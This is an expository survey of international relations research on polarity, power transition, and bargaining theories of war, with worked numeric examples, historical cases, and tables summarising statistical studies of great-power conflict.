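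Both errors are less dangerous in a bipolar world. A superpower cannot leave its rival for another great power to confront, and it can restrain or abandon an ally without risking its own survival, as the United States did when it forced Britain and France to withdraw from Suez in 1956.

### Three powers

Most scholars classify a system of three powers as multipolar, but it lacks some of the safeguards of a larger system. If two of the three combine, there is no fourth power to restore the balance.

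Randall Schweller, in *Deadly Imbalances* (1998), used tripolarity to explain the Second World War. He counted as a pole any state with more than half the military resources of the strongest. By this measure, the poles from the later 1930s on were Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States. Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to overturn the existing order, and the United States stood aside. Germany could therefore make a pact with the Soviet Union, defeat the lesser powers in the west and then attack the Soviet Union. Schweller's explanation depends on the three states' aims as well as their number.

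Dylan Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, rejects the example because Schweller's own figures for military power in 1940 put France in the lead alongside Germany and the Soviet Union, which looks more like multipolarity. He prefers to study ancient systems, where he thinks the three poles stand out more clearly.

Some theorists also argue that a world of three powers is safe. R. Harrison Wagner argued in 1986 that among three roughly equal powers, if A attacks B, C has to help B, because otherwise C would soon face an enemy twice its size. A can foresee this, so it does not attack. Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose added in 1989 that three powers may be safer than two, since with only two, no third party can rescue one that weakens. Motin answers that C might join the attack instead. Any friendship between two powers is then a mortal threat to the third, which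 may not last long without an ally.

He claims that tripolar systems have more great-power wars than others, that the two weaker powers tend to ally against the strongest, and that when one power collapses the other two rush to seize its territory. To illustrate the claim about alliances, he gives the powers 9, 6 and 3 points of strength. If the weakest helps the strongest destroy the middle power, it might end up with 5 points and the strongest with 13. If it helps the middle power destroy the strongest, it might end up with 6 and the middle power with 12. The weakest does better by opposing the strongest, but either victory leaves it facing a much stronger neighbor with no possible ally. It therefore has the most to lose if the system of three breaks down.

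Motin tests these claims by counting "central wars", intense conflicts that involve most of the great powers and could threaten the survival of at least one.

| System | Powers, strongest first | Central wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, 281–202 BC | Egypt, the Seleucid Empire, Macedon | 4 | 20 years |
| China, AD 214–264 | Wei, Wu, Shu (from 219) | 3 | 17 years |
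| China, AD 534–577 | Eastern Wei, Liang, Western Wei (until 548) | 2 | 22 years |

Together the cases cover 174 years and nine central wars, or about one every 19 years. Motin gives one every 35 years under bipolarity and one every 39 under multipolarity. The second-ranked power started seven of the nine wars, and the weakest started none. He suggests that the second-ranked power attacks because it hopes to replace the leader and expects the weakest power not to help the leader.

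The pattern of alliances is less regular. Macedon and the Seleucids, who ruled much of western Asia, were on good terms for most of the period. Shu and Wu cooperated against Wei for about forty years, but Wu had earlier declared allegiance to Wei and attacked Shu. In the last case the two weaker states never formed an open alliance, and in 550 Western Wei invaded Liang.

The evidence for predatory behavior is stronger, since such behavior appears four times. When rebellion crippled Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucids secretly agreed in 203 BC to divide its possessions, and only Roman intervention stopped them from completing the division. Wu tried to help Shu against Wei in 263, and when that failed it sent troops to seize what it could of Shu's territory. Both northern states took land from Liang after a revolt broke out there in 548, and Chen, the dynasty that succeeded Liang, took land from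 its northern neighbor in 577 as a rival conquered it.

Motin chose cases that differed in almost everything except the number of powers, so that anything they had in common would probably come from that number. But each system also grew out of a broken empire, whether Alexander's or a unified China, that its rulers wanted to restore. Rulers competing to restore the same empire have reasons to fight that don't depend on there being three of them.

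The counts of wars and poles are also open to dispute. Motin himself says that one could treat the whole Three Kingdoms period as a single war. Shu had about 102,000 soldiers just before its fall, against some 500,000 for Wei, so a threshold like Schweller's would probably not count Shu as a pole. With only nine wars, classifying one or two cases differently would noticeably change the average.

The comparison rates also change in a larger dataset that Motin mentions in a footnote, where bipolar systems have a central war every 31 years and multipolar systems every 85. Tripolarity still looks worst, but in both sets of figures central wars are less frequent with many powers than with two, which supports Deutsch and Singer against Waltz. However, the figures don't account for how severe each war was, and the multipolar total includes both world wars. Three powers form three pairs rather than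 one, but on these figures tripolar systems have central wars less than twice as often as bipolar ones, so each pair may be no more dangerous than the pair in a bipolar system.

Motin believes China, Russia and the United States now form a tripolar system, and expects China and Russia to keep working together against the United States. Others count one or two poles. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* cites leaders who speak of a multipolar era, including India's Narendra Modi, who wants to hasten it, and France's Emmanuel Macron, who said Europe should try to become a "third pole". Their statements are better evidence of what governments want than of how power is distributed.

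### Nuclear weapons and the number of powers

Deutsch and Singer noted in a footnote that their argument did not account for radical changes in weapons. Two years later, *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) described how such changes had brought two bodies of theory into conflict. Traditional balance-of-power theorists thought that, other things being equal, many powers were safer than two. Arms-control theorists thought that each additional nuclear power directly threatened stability, and that deterrence worked best between two.

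Motin gives a modern reason for the arms-control view. A state with two nuclear rivals may fear that a war with one would leave it too few weapons to deter the other, so it has a reason to build more. When it does, both rivals must consider whether their own arsenals are still large enough. Limits are also harder to negotiate, and American officials have said that future agreements with Russia need to include China.

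Waltz thought such fears rested on a misunderstanding of deterrence. With conventional forces, a government contemplating war has to compare armies, guess who will join which side and estimate how quickly each will fight. If it is unsure about any of these, it may be tempted to attack. But if its target can retaliate with even a few nuclear warheads after being struck first, most of those calculations stop mattering, because no conquest would be worth the damage. The target needs neither an ally nor an arsenal as large as its rivals' combined. In 1993 Waltz remarked that nuclear weapons restore much of the simplicity lost when a bipolar world becomes multipolar.

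## Is war likelier between equals, between unequals, or when power shifts?

The number of great powers in a system does not show how evenly matched they are or which of them is gaining. Mearsheimer held that both bipolar and multipolar systems are most peaceful when their great powers are equally strong. A. F. K. Organski, an American political scientist, had argued nearly the opposite in his textbook *World Politics* (1958), which introduced power transition theory. He thought an even match was dangerous because both sides could hope to win. A much stronger state, he wrote, "need not fight at all to get what it wants", and a much weaker one would be foolish to try.

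### Power transition theory

Organski pictured international politics as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it, and middling and small states underneath. The dominant state and its friends maintain an order that suits them. But countries industrialize at different times, and sometimes a large latecomer catches up with the leader within a few decades. If the latecomer is content with the existing rules, war need not follow. If it is dissatisfied, the risk of a major war peaks as it draws level with the leader and begins to overtake it. The American economy passed Britain's in the late nineteenth century without a war. Power transition theorists explain this by saying that Americans had little quarrel with the order Britain ran. Germany, which fought Britain twice, was dissatisfied with that order.

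Gilpin's cycle also ends in a war between a leader and a challenger, but Organski tied the danger to a particular moment, which makes his claim easier to test. He and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980) by pairing the strongest states between 1860 and 1975, following each pair for roughly twenty years at a time, and measuring power by national output. This gave them twenty cases. No major war broke out in the four cases where one state was much stronger, or in the six where the two were about equal but neither was overtaking the other. Five of the ten cases where one state overtook the other led to war.

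The result suggests that the danger comes from overtaking rather than equality. But the evidence is thin, because the five cases include both world wars, each of which set several pairs of states fighting at once, so the cases are not independent. Organski and Kugler also did not measure dissatisfaction, the other half of the theory. Without a measure, it is easy to call a rising state dissatisfied because it fought.

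### What studies of pairs found

Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, compared every pair of states in the world from 1816 to 1965. Taken one at a time, seven features were generally associated with the outbreak of war: being neighbors, being about equal in power, including a major power, being allied, being undemocratic, being economically advanced and being heavily armed. These features overlap, since neighbors, for example, are also more likely to be allies. When Bremer accounted for all seven together, two of the associations reversed, and allies and advanced economies were less likely to fight than other pairs.

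Equality still mattered, but not very much. Bremer ranks six conditions that make war more likely, and neither state being far stronger than the other comes fifth, behind a shared border, the lack of an alliance, the lack of an advanced economy and the lack of democracy, and ahead of only the presence of a major power. By this ranking, whether two neighbors are allies is a better guide to their risk of war than how evenly matched their armies are.

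A decade later, Levy (2002) judged in *War and Peace*, a survey of the field, that the evidence on pairs of states "strongly supports" the view that preponderance, rather than parity, favors peace. He cited a 1996 volume by Kugler and Douglas Lemke, who were hardly neutral, since Kugler had helped build power transition theory. But Bremer's study, which was not designed around that theory, supports the same conclusion.

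Other findings conflict. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) lists one study that found an even distribution of power more peaceful, two that found preponderance more peaceful, and two that found no significant relationship. Another study found an even distribution safer in the nineteenth century and more dangerous in the twentieth. Yet another found war least likely when power was either even or very uneven. Woosang Kim, whose work supports the preponderance view, counted each side's allies as well as its own strength. He found that rough equality was associated with great-power war between 1648 and 1815, before industrialization could have driven the shifts that Organski described.

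### Why pairs do not settle the matter for systems

Even a firm finding about pairs of states would not show which kind of system is safest. For example, a system might have ten states, and so 45 pairs, with the great powers all equal to one another and the small states all equal to one another.

| Great powers among the ten | Unequal pairs | Equal pairs of great powers | Equal pairs of small states |
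|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 0 | 36 |
| Two | 16 | 1 | 28 |
| Five | 25 | 10 | 10 |

If the risk of war depended only on equality within pairs of states, the unipolar world would be the most dangerous, because it has 36 equal pairs, compared with 29 in the world with two great powers and 20 in the world with five. These counts don't predict actual danger, because most small states are too far apart to fight and wars between great powers are usually far deadlier. But a single preponderant state leaves the others as evenly matched with each other as before, so even if preponderance within pairs is peaceful, a world with one preponderant state isn't necessarily peaceful.

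Pairs of states also affect one another through alliances. Comparing Germany with France alone in 1914 would miss the Russian army, on which French plans depended. And an unequal pair may be at peace because the weaker state has already given up whatever it might have fought for, which a theorist who cares about the independence of states would not count as a success.

Levy suggests that each theory could be right about a different system. Balance-of-power theorists usually mean land armies and the danger that one state will conquer Europe, whereas hegemonic theorists usually mean dominance in world finance, trade and naval power. European states formed coalitions against Napoleon, but not in the same way against nineteenth-century Britain, whose army was too small to conquer the Continent. Levy thinks the most dangerous combination is a weakening naval leader and a growing concentration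 of military power on the Continent. The wars of Louis XIV came as the Dutch lost their economic lead, and the two world wars came as Britain lost its lead. He says scholars have not worked out how the two systems interact.

### The gap between power and benefits

Studies that compare only power leave out what each state already has. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose two people are dividing $100, and either can choose to fight for the whole sum. Each has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs each of them $20. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. Whatever the odds, the cost of fighting leaves some range of bargains that both sides prefer to war. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides did not reach such a bargain.

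The same reasoning shows which state, if either, has a motive to fight. Suppose everything in dispute between states A and B is worth 1. A holds a share q and B holds the rest. A would win a war with probability p, the winner takes everything, and war does each side damage worth 0.1. Fighting is worth p − 0.1 to A, so A gains by it if p − 0.1 is more than q. Fighting is worth 1 − p − 0.1 to B, which holds 1 − q, so B gains by it if q − 0.1 is more than p.

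| A's share | A's chance of winning | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | Who gains by fighting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | A |

The motive to fight depends on the mismatch between power and benefits. When the prize is evenly split, neither side gains by fighting if p is between 0.4 and 0.6. When A holds 0.9, neither gains if p is 0.8 or more. Equals have no reason to fight in the top row, but in the fourth row B has a strong one because it holds only a tenth of the prize. In the last row, A has a motive to fight even though it would probably lose.

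Powell reached this conclusion with a fuller model, in which states trade offers until they agree or one attacks. He showed that each of the two older schools had described only half of what happens when one side grows stronger. The weaker side becomes readier to accept any given demand, as Organski said, but the stronger side also demands more. The net effect depends on the existing division of benefits. War is least likely when that division matches the balance of power, whether or not power is evenly split, and generally becomes more likely as the mismatch grows. The statistical studies may disagree because most compared states' power without measuring whether their benefits matched it. The mismatch also gives Organski's "dissatisfaction" a definition that does not depend on who started a war.

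States with a motive to fight may still settle. In the second row, A can get 0.7 by fighting and B can expect only 0.1, so both would prefer a new division that gave A 0.75. In Powell's model, states that know each other's costs and chances of winning always settle, and war occurs only when there is uncertainty. Suppose B does not know whether war would cost A 0.1 or 0.2. Offering A 0.7 would satisfy it in either case and leave B with 0.3. Offering 0.6 would leave B with 0.4 but would satisfy A only if its cost is 0.2. If B thinks there is a four-in-five chance of that, the smaller offer is worth 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34 to B, so B makes it and accepts a one-in-five risk of war. A cannot remove the risk by announcing that its cost is low, because it would have reason to say so even if the cost were high.

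Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that if war depends on what leaders cannot know about each other, researchers cannot know it either, and two disputes that look identical may end differently. He compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The gap is also hard to measure. One recent method trains a statistical model on past wars to estimate the chance that one state would beat another, which is p in the example. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online course text, describes this estimate as a measure of power. Scholars have no equally direct measure of q, because states dispute rank, influence and the rules of trade as well as land.

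### Preventive war

Powell's 1996 model holds the balance of power fixed, so it leaves out the shifts in power that worried Organski most. Fearon showed that an expected shift can cause war even when neither side is uncertain about anything, because the side that will grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once it has done so. This is known as a commitment problem.

Suppose the prize now returns every period, like a province's yearly revenue, and both sides value each period at nine-tenths of the one before. An income of 1 per period is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. A's chance of winning a war is 0.3 now but will be 0.8 from the next period on. The winner keeps the prize permanently, and war costs each side 0.1 in every period from the war onward.

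If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a period, which is worth 6 today. If it keeps the peace, it can have at most the whole prize, 1, in the first period. After that, A could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a period by fighting and will accept no less, so B can keep at most 0.3 a period. Those later periods are worth 0.9 × 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 2.7 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 3.7 to B, so B attacks.

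War leaves both sides worse off than a permanent split of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. The split would be worth 3 to A and 7 to B, while war is worth only 2 and 6. Both would agree to this split today, but they know A would gain by breaking the agreement next period, and under anarchy nobody can make A keep its word.

Fearon stressed that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack. His example was the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over the oil Americans relied on.

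The mechanism does not depend on parity either. If A's chance of winning rose from 0.05 to 0.35, A would still be much the weaker state, but war now would be worth more to B (8.5) than peace (at most 7.75). The size and speed of the change matter, as do the cost of war and how much governments care about the future. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of the original example at a time.

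| Change to the example | War now is worth to B | Peace is worth to B, at most | Can peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3.7 | No |
| A's chance rises only to 0.5 | 6 | 6.4 | Yes |
| It rises to 0.8 by 0.1 a period | 6 | 5.9 | No |
| It rises to 0.8 by 0.05 a period | 6 | 7.3 | Yes |
| War costs each side 0.25 a period | 4.5 | 5.05 | Yes |
| Each period counts half as much as the one before | 1.2 | 1.3 | Yes |
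| An outside authority holds A to a share of 0.3 | 6 | 7 | Yes |

A slow rise helps keep the peace because A, while still weak, will accept little or nothing for several periods, knowing that better terms are coming. B then gets many good years before its position worsens. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different kinds of war, including preventive wars and wars over territory that would strengthen whoever got it. A technology that sharply raised one state's chances within a few years, as some people expect AI to do, would create the kind of shift that is hardest to settle peacefully.

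Rising states can sometimes slow or limit their own rise, and they might benefit from doing so. In the example, if A could stop at 0.5, it could expect at least 0.4 in every later period, worth 3.6 today, compared with the 2 it gets if B attacks. Fearon read the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it. This works only if states can reliably transfer the source of their power. They can hand over a province, but a high birth rate or a lead in engineering is much harder to transfer.

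All these figures rest on strong assumptions: there are only two states, each acts as a single rational decision-maker, and both know exactly how A's chances will change. "At most" in the table also means that A gives B the best terms A could tolerate. If A instead drives the hardest possible bargain in every later period, peace in the original example is worth only 1.9 to B. Fearon's own version assumes this hard bargaining and a one-time loss to each side from fighting. With the same odds, B would attack unless that loss was at least 6, more than half the value of holding the whole prize forever.

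Assuming that a victory lasts forever makes war look more attractive than it is. Organski and Kugler found that the losers of major wars usually regained their expected economic position within about fifteen to twenty years. A leader who knew this would expect a preventive war to only delay a rival's rise and to leave that rival with a grievance.

### Did fear of decline cause real wars?

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The First World War is the standard example. German leaders watched Russian military power grow and thought their position would only get worse. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but Fearon points out that nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. He also thinks Taylor's kind of explanation goes too far in this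 case, because Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fear of decline therefore made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

A concession can itself shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Britain's path to war the same year is hard to explain by uncertainty alone. British leaders made repeated concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. Powell notes that they decided to fight as they became more certain of his aims, because they had concluded that no concession they could accept would satisfy him.

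Levy doubts that a shift in power is ever enough to cause war without an existing quarrel. His clearest case of force used almost entirely for preventive reasons is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but even then he thinks Israel would probably not have attacked a similar reactor in Egypt, with which it had made peace. This limits what the example with A and B can explain, because the model treats all disputes over the prize alike, whereas real governments rarely go to war to stop a friend from growing richer.

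### The record of rising powers

The best-known count of past transitions is in *Destined for War* (2017), a book about the United States and China by the American political scientist Graham Allison. He identified sixteen cases in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that twelve ended in war. His four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s.

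Several of the wars he counts are not transitions in Organski's sense. Japan's economy was a fraction of the size of the United States' when it attacked in 1941, and Sweden was never close to overtaking the Habsburgs in the Thirty Years' War. Peaceful rises are also easier to overlook than wars, which have names and dates. If a stricter definition removed three of the wars and a wider search added four peaceful cases, the proportion would fall from 75 percent to 53 percent. Neither figure would reliably predict the outcome for a particular pair of states, because the cases range from Renaissance kingdoms to nuclear superpowers.

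Xinru Ma and David Kang, in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), criticize the evidence behind power transition theory. They reviewed articles in leading journals and found that the cases were nearly all European and later than the 1820s, with none from East Asia before the late nineteenth century. In their view, this has led scholars to overestimate how often power transitions cause wars. Michael Beckley, in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), questions the theory's timing. He argues that rising states have tended to become aggressive when their growth slowed and they realized they would not catch up. If so, war may come without the overtaking that Organski considered dangerous.

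In the doctoral thesis *Rising Powers, Subordinate Monopolization, and Major Interstate War*, Gill-Tiney (2023) argues that whether a power's rise ends in war depends on how it treats weaker states. A growing economy needs markets, materials and bases abroad, and other major powers usually have interests in the same places. Conflict is much less likely if the rising power leaves those places open to them than if it tries to shut them out. In 1901 the Japanese statesman Itō Hirobumi went to St. Petersburg and offered to recognize Russian control of Manchuria in return for Japanese control of Korea. Russia would not accept Japanese military use of Korea, and the two went to war in 1904, although Japan posed no threat to the Russian heartland thousands of kilometers away.

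Gill-Tiney tested the argument on the disputes of rising powers from 1816 to 2010 and found that it held up more consistently than explanations based on relative power, status or domestic politics. The study covers only thirteen rising powers, however, and its main statistical measure is violent disputes between major powers, most of which stop short of full-scale war. The finding still fits the bargaining model, because a rising power that keeps markets open to its rivals leaves them a larger share of the prize. Openness also faces the commitment problem, since a state that leaves a port open while weak may close it once strong.

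## What do the statistics of past wars show about polarity?

If the number of great powers or the balance of strength among them affects war, wars should be rarer or smaller in some periods than in others. Political scientists have looked for such differences since the 1960s. Large wars seem to have been more common when several powers had similar strength, but findings conflict on whether the distribution of power affects how often wars of any size break out.

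### Concentrated power and the size of wars

J. David Singer and Karl Deutsch argued in 1964 that several powers were safer than two. Singer also built up the Correlates of War project, a database of wars, alliances and national strength since 1816 that many later researchers have used. In 1972 he, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published a study covering 1820 to 1965 that compared how unevenly the major powers shared strength with the amount of war that followed, counted in nation-months. A war in which three states fight for ten months counts as thirty nation-months.

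In the nineteenth century, the major powers fought less when their strength was fairly even, as balance-of-power theorists expected. The pattern reversed in the twentieth century, when they fought less if strength was concentrated, as Organski expected, so neither theory fits the whole period.

Their index of concentration runs from 0, when all the major powers are equal, to 1, when one of them has everything. It is the standard deviation of the powers' shares divided by the highest value possible for that number of powers. The table shows the index for four imaginary systems of five powers.

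| Shares of the five powers (percent) | Concentration index | Share of the top two (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 48, 13, 13, 13, 13 | 0.35 | 61 |
| 37, 37, 9, 9, 8 | 0.35 | 74 |
| 30, 30, 30, 5, 5 | 0.31 | 60 |

The second and third systems have the same score, although one has a single dominant state and the other has two leading states. We therefore cannot tell from a link between high scores and peace whether hegemony or bipolarity is responsible.

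Frank Wayman's 1984 paper *Bipolarity and War* used the same data and added a simpler measure, the top two powers' share. It classed a system as "power bipolar" if that share was above half. By this rule, the last three systems in the table are all bipolar, even the one with three equal leaders. About two-thirds of the years from 1815 to 1965 were also bipolar, although there were never fewer than four major powers.

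Power was spread out in the other 34 percent of the years, which had 27 percent of the major powers' interstate wars, so wars were slightly rarer in those years. But three-quarters of those wars were of high magnitude, including both world wars, compared with one-quarter in the bipolar years. By these figures, large wars broke out about twice as often per year when power was spread out, while small wars broke out about four times as often when it was concentrated. Both groups contain few wars, and Wayman noted that the contrast shrinks but does not disappear if the cutoffs change.

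Some earlier scholars had expected the opposite. Michael Haas wrote in 1970 that bipolarity brings "fewer but longer wars". Wayman suspected that Haas had classified whole historical systems as bipolar or multipolar by impression, without saying whether he was judging the great powers' strength or their alliances.

### Alliance blocs

Those two things can differ a great deal. Wayman used Europe to show that strength and alignment can combine in four ways.

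| | Many loose alignments | Two hostile blocs |
|---|---|---|
| **Several comparable powers** | After 1919, before Hitler's rise | Second World War |
| **Two dominant powers** | Early 1970s | Early 1950s |

To measure alignment, he counted major powers that all had defense pacts with one another as one pole, then divided the number of poles by the number of major powers. In 1955 the United States, Britain and France formed one bloc. If the Soviet Union and China, allies since 1950, formed another, the five powers made two poles, for a score of 0.4. A score of 1 means there were no blocs.

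Over the whole period, this score had almost no correlation with either measure of concentrated power (0.01 and 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Studies that use one label for both alliances and strength have therefore mixed two nearly unrelated things. Wayman thought separating them could reconcile Waltz with Deutsch and Singer, because Waltz's argument was about the superpowers' strength, while much of Deutsch and Singer's was about cross-cutting ties. If so, two dominant powers with loose alliances might be safer than any other combination.

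The evidence on alliances is weaker than the evidence on strength. In the twentieth century, war tended to decrease after blocs loosened. The correlation between changes in the two was −0.56, accounting for about 31 percent of the variation. In the nineteenth century, war tended to increase after blocs loosened. Wayman suggested that rising hostility led governments to leave their blocs to keep their options open, and also led them to fight. Loosening would then have been a sign of danger rather than its cause, but he had no measure of hostility to test this.

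In 1975, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had reached a different result for the twentieth century, finding more war when there were more blocs that could come into conflict. But he counted blocs among all states, not just the major powers. Adding an eleventh bloc to ten raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 55, so in 1960 a bloc made up of Finland and Mongolia added ten pairs, as many as NATO did. By his measure, the 1950s were among the four decades with the most multipolar alliances, although by Wayman's, no decade since the Napoleonic Wars had been more bipolar.

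Bueno de Mesquita's later study, *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War* (1978), found no support for the standard hypotheses about polarity. He objected that they assumed all leaders react to uncertainty in the same way. He also argued that uncertainty comes from changes in the structure of the system rather than from the structure itself, and he linked twentieth-century wars to blocs becoming tighter. That fits the argument that a shift in power is more dangerous than any fixed distribution of it, although he measured alliances rather than power.

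### Five centuries of war

Data that begin in 1816 contain few changes in polarity, but William Thompson's 1986 study covered 1494 to 1983. He found, with exceptions, that "global powers" fought each other least near unipolarity and most under multipolarity. This is some of the best statistical support for the view that one leading state keeps the peace.

Thompson defines global powers as states whose navies can operate across oceans. Austria is not on his list, so Prussia's eighteenth-century wars against it count only when they involved Britain, France or another naval power. Levy's distinction between land and sea power matters here because Thompson's result may support leadership at sea without showing that dominance on land is equally peaceful.

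Ted Hopf made a much narrower comparison in 1991. Europe was multipolar from 1495 to 1521 and then bipolar until 1559, after Charles V had brought Spain, the Low Countries and the Holy Roman Empire under his rule. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), Hopf found that wars were about equally frequent in both periods and attributed this to the balance between attack and defense, which had not changed. The comparison avoids the effects of nuclear weapons, but it covers only two periods in one region, and both were violent.

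### Tests since 1990

Edward Mansfield's *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (1992) opens by acknowledging that earlier research had reached no consensus. Balance-of-power theorists had expected war to become steadily more frequent as power became more concentrated, while preponderance theorists had expected it to become steadily less frequent. Mansfield found an upside-down U, with the most wars at middling levels of concentration and fewer at either extreme.

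Such a curve can mislead anyone who sees only part of it. Suppose that five wars a decade break out at middling concentration and two at either extreme. A researcher studying a rise from low to middling concentration would conclude that concentration causes war, while one studying a rise from middling to high would conclude that it prevents war. This is one possible explanation for the reversal between centuries that Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found.

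Mansfield also separated concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality among them. Each affected war, but its effect depended on the other. Adding a major power to a group of equals may therefore have a different effect from adding one to a group with a clear leader.

In later research, the political scientist Konstantinos Travlos also took cooperation into account, scoring each year by how far the major powers managed conflict together. A year gains one point if the overwhelming majority of them belong to a common security institution or take part in a common congress, and another point if they share an alliance that does not target any outside major power. It loses 1.5 points if some of them have allied against another. The early Vienna system (1816–1822) has the highest total, 2, and the main Cold War years (1950–1970) have the lowest, −1.5.

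Combined with measures of concentration for 1816 to 2007, these scores suggest that a more peaceful world requires both concentrated power and cooperation among the strongest states. If so, Kindleberger and Keohane were each partly right, because a dominant state would need willing partners and institutions would work better with strong states behind them. The scale depends on some debatable choices. Travlos set the 1.5-point penalty on theoretical grounds, and it is large enough to cancel one form of cooperation but not both. He first measured hostility by counting formal alliances against a named enemy, but these disappeared in 1945, so for later years he had to count allies that had the same strategic rival.

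Nilsson (2021), in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, studied the duration of wars from 1816 to 1992 using five measures of polarity and a hazards model, which estimates how likely an ongoing war is to end at each point. He found what he called initial support for the view that wars last longer on average when there are more poles. This contradicts Haas on duration but is consistent with Wayman, because longer wars add up to more nation-months.

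The newest historical test compares bipolarity with unipolarity. In *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) used a database of American wars, threats, displays of force and uses of force from 1776 to 2019. After accounting for earlier interventions and other influences, they found that the United States intervened abroad significantly more often after 1990 than during the Cold War. They warned that this result applies to the dominant state and not necessarily to the whole system. American interventions could rise sharply while wars among other states decline.

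| Test | Years | Measure of polarity | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, Bremer and Stuckey (1972) | 1820–1965 | Concentration of strength among major powers | Nation-months of war | With more concentration, more war in the 19th century and less in the 20th |
| Bueno de Mesquita (1978) | 19th and 20th centuries | Structure of blocs and changes in it | Occurrence and duration of war | No support for standard hypotheses; 20th-century war went with tightening blocs |
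| Wayman (1984) | 1815–1965 | Top two powers' share of strength | Size of each war | Bigger wars when power was spread out |
| Wayman (1984) | 1815–1965 | Alliance blocs | Nation-months of war | Tighter blocs, more war in the 20th century; the reverse in the 19th |
| Thompson (1986) | 1494–1983 | Naval strength | War between global powers | Least near unipolarity, most under multipolarity, with exceptions |
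| Hopf (1991) | 1495–1559 | Multipolar, then bipolar from 1521 | Frequency of war | About the same in both periods |
| Mansfield (1992) | 19th and 20th centuries | Number of major powers and inequality among them | Frequency of war | Most at middling concentration |
| Travlos's scale, with concentration | 1816–2007 | Concentration and great-power cooperation | Conflict between states | Both needed for a more peaceful world |
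| Nilsson (2021) | 1816–1992 | Five measures | Duration of war | More poles, longer wars |
| Hägerdal and colleagues (2025) | 1945–2019 | Bipolar to 1990, then unipolar | American interventions | More frequent after 1990 |

The results conflict less than they first appear to, because four of the rows measure how large or long wars were, or how much war there was in total, while others measure how often wars broke out. Choices about what to count also explain much of the disagreement.

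### What counts as a pole

Researchers do not agree on which systems were bipolar. Wayman treated Greece before the Peloponnesian War as multipolar, because Athens and Sparta both had allies they needed to keep. Athens would not let its friend Corcyra lose its navy to Corinth, and Sparta needed Corinth's wealth. Most writers use the same war as an example of a bipolar system that failed. The Stimson Center describes the eighteenth-century rivalry between Britain and France as bipolar, although by the usual count Europe then had at least three great powers.

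Three studies classified the international system in 1919 differently, as unipolar, balanced multipolar and unbalanced multipolar. Each label is defensible. The United States had by far the largest economy, but it was demobilizing and soon refused to join the League of Nations. Britain and France had large armies and empires, while Germany had lost the war and Russia was fighting a civil war. The Second World War counts as evidence against dominance by one state if a researcher extends the unipolar label to the following years, and against multipolarity if the researcher extends either of the other labels.

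One way to avoid such judgments is to set a threshold. Under one common rule, a system is unipolar if one state has half of its power resources and bipolar if two states together have half. Another is to use the Correlates of War list of major powers, which had between four and eight members from 1816 to 2007. By that count the world was never unipolar or bipolar in those years, so a statistical model that uses only the number of major powers cannot test the effects of either system.

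The present is just as hard to classify. Mearsheimer dates the end of unipolarity to about 2017, while William Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks argue that the world is still partly unipolar. Motin counts three poles because he requires a pole to have a large army, a nuclear arsenal that could survive an attack, and an arms industry that can sustain both without outside help. He therefore excludes the European Union, which has no unified command, and India, which depends on foreign weapons and technology. Scholars' criteria for earlier eras vary just as much. David Wilkinson identified poles from historians' narratives, and Nerses Kopalyan included political power and the power of ideas.

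### Measuring national strength

Most of the tests that measure strength use the project's index of national capabilities, which averages a state's percentage of the world total in six categories. The example below compares two invented states, which together have only part of the world's total.

| Category | Large, poorer state (percent) | Smaller, richer state (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20 | 5 |
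| Urban population | 16 | 8 |
| Iron and steel | 25 | 10 |
| Energy use | 18 | 20 |
| Soldiers | 12 | 7 |
| Military spending | 6 | 40 |
| **Average** | **16.2** | **15.0** |

The poorer state ranks higher, although the richer one spends almost seven times as much on its forces. The real index has the same problem. It shows that China had overtaken the United States by the 1990s, when few observers doubted American dominance. The index counts people and steel, which made more sense in the era of mass armies, and it omits nuclear weapons.

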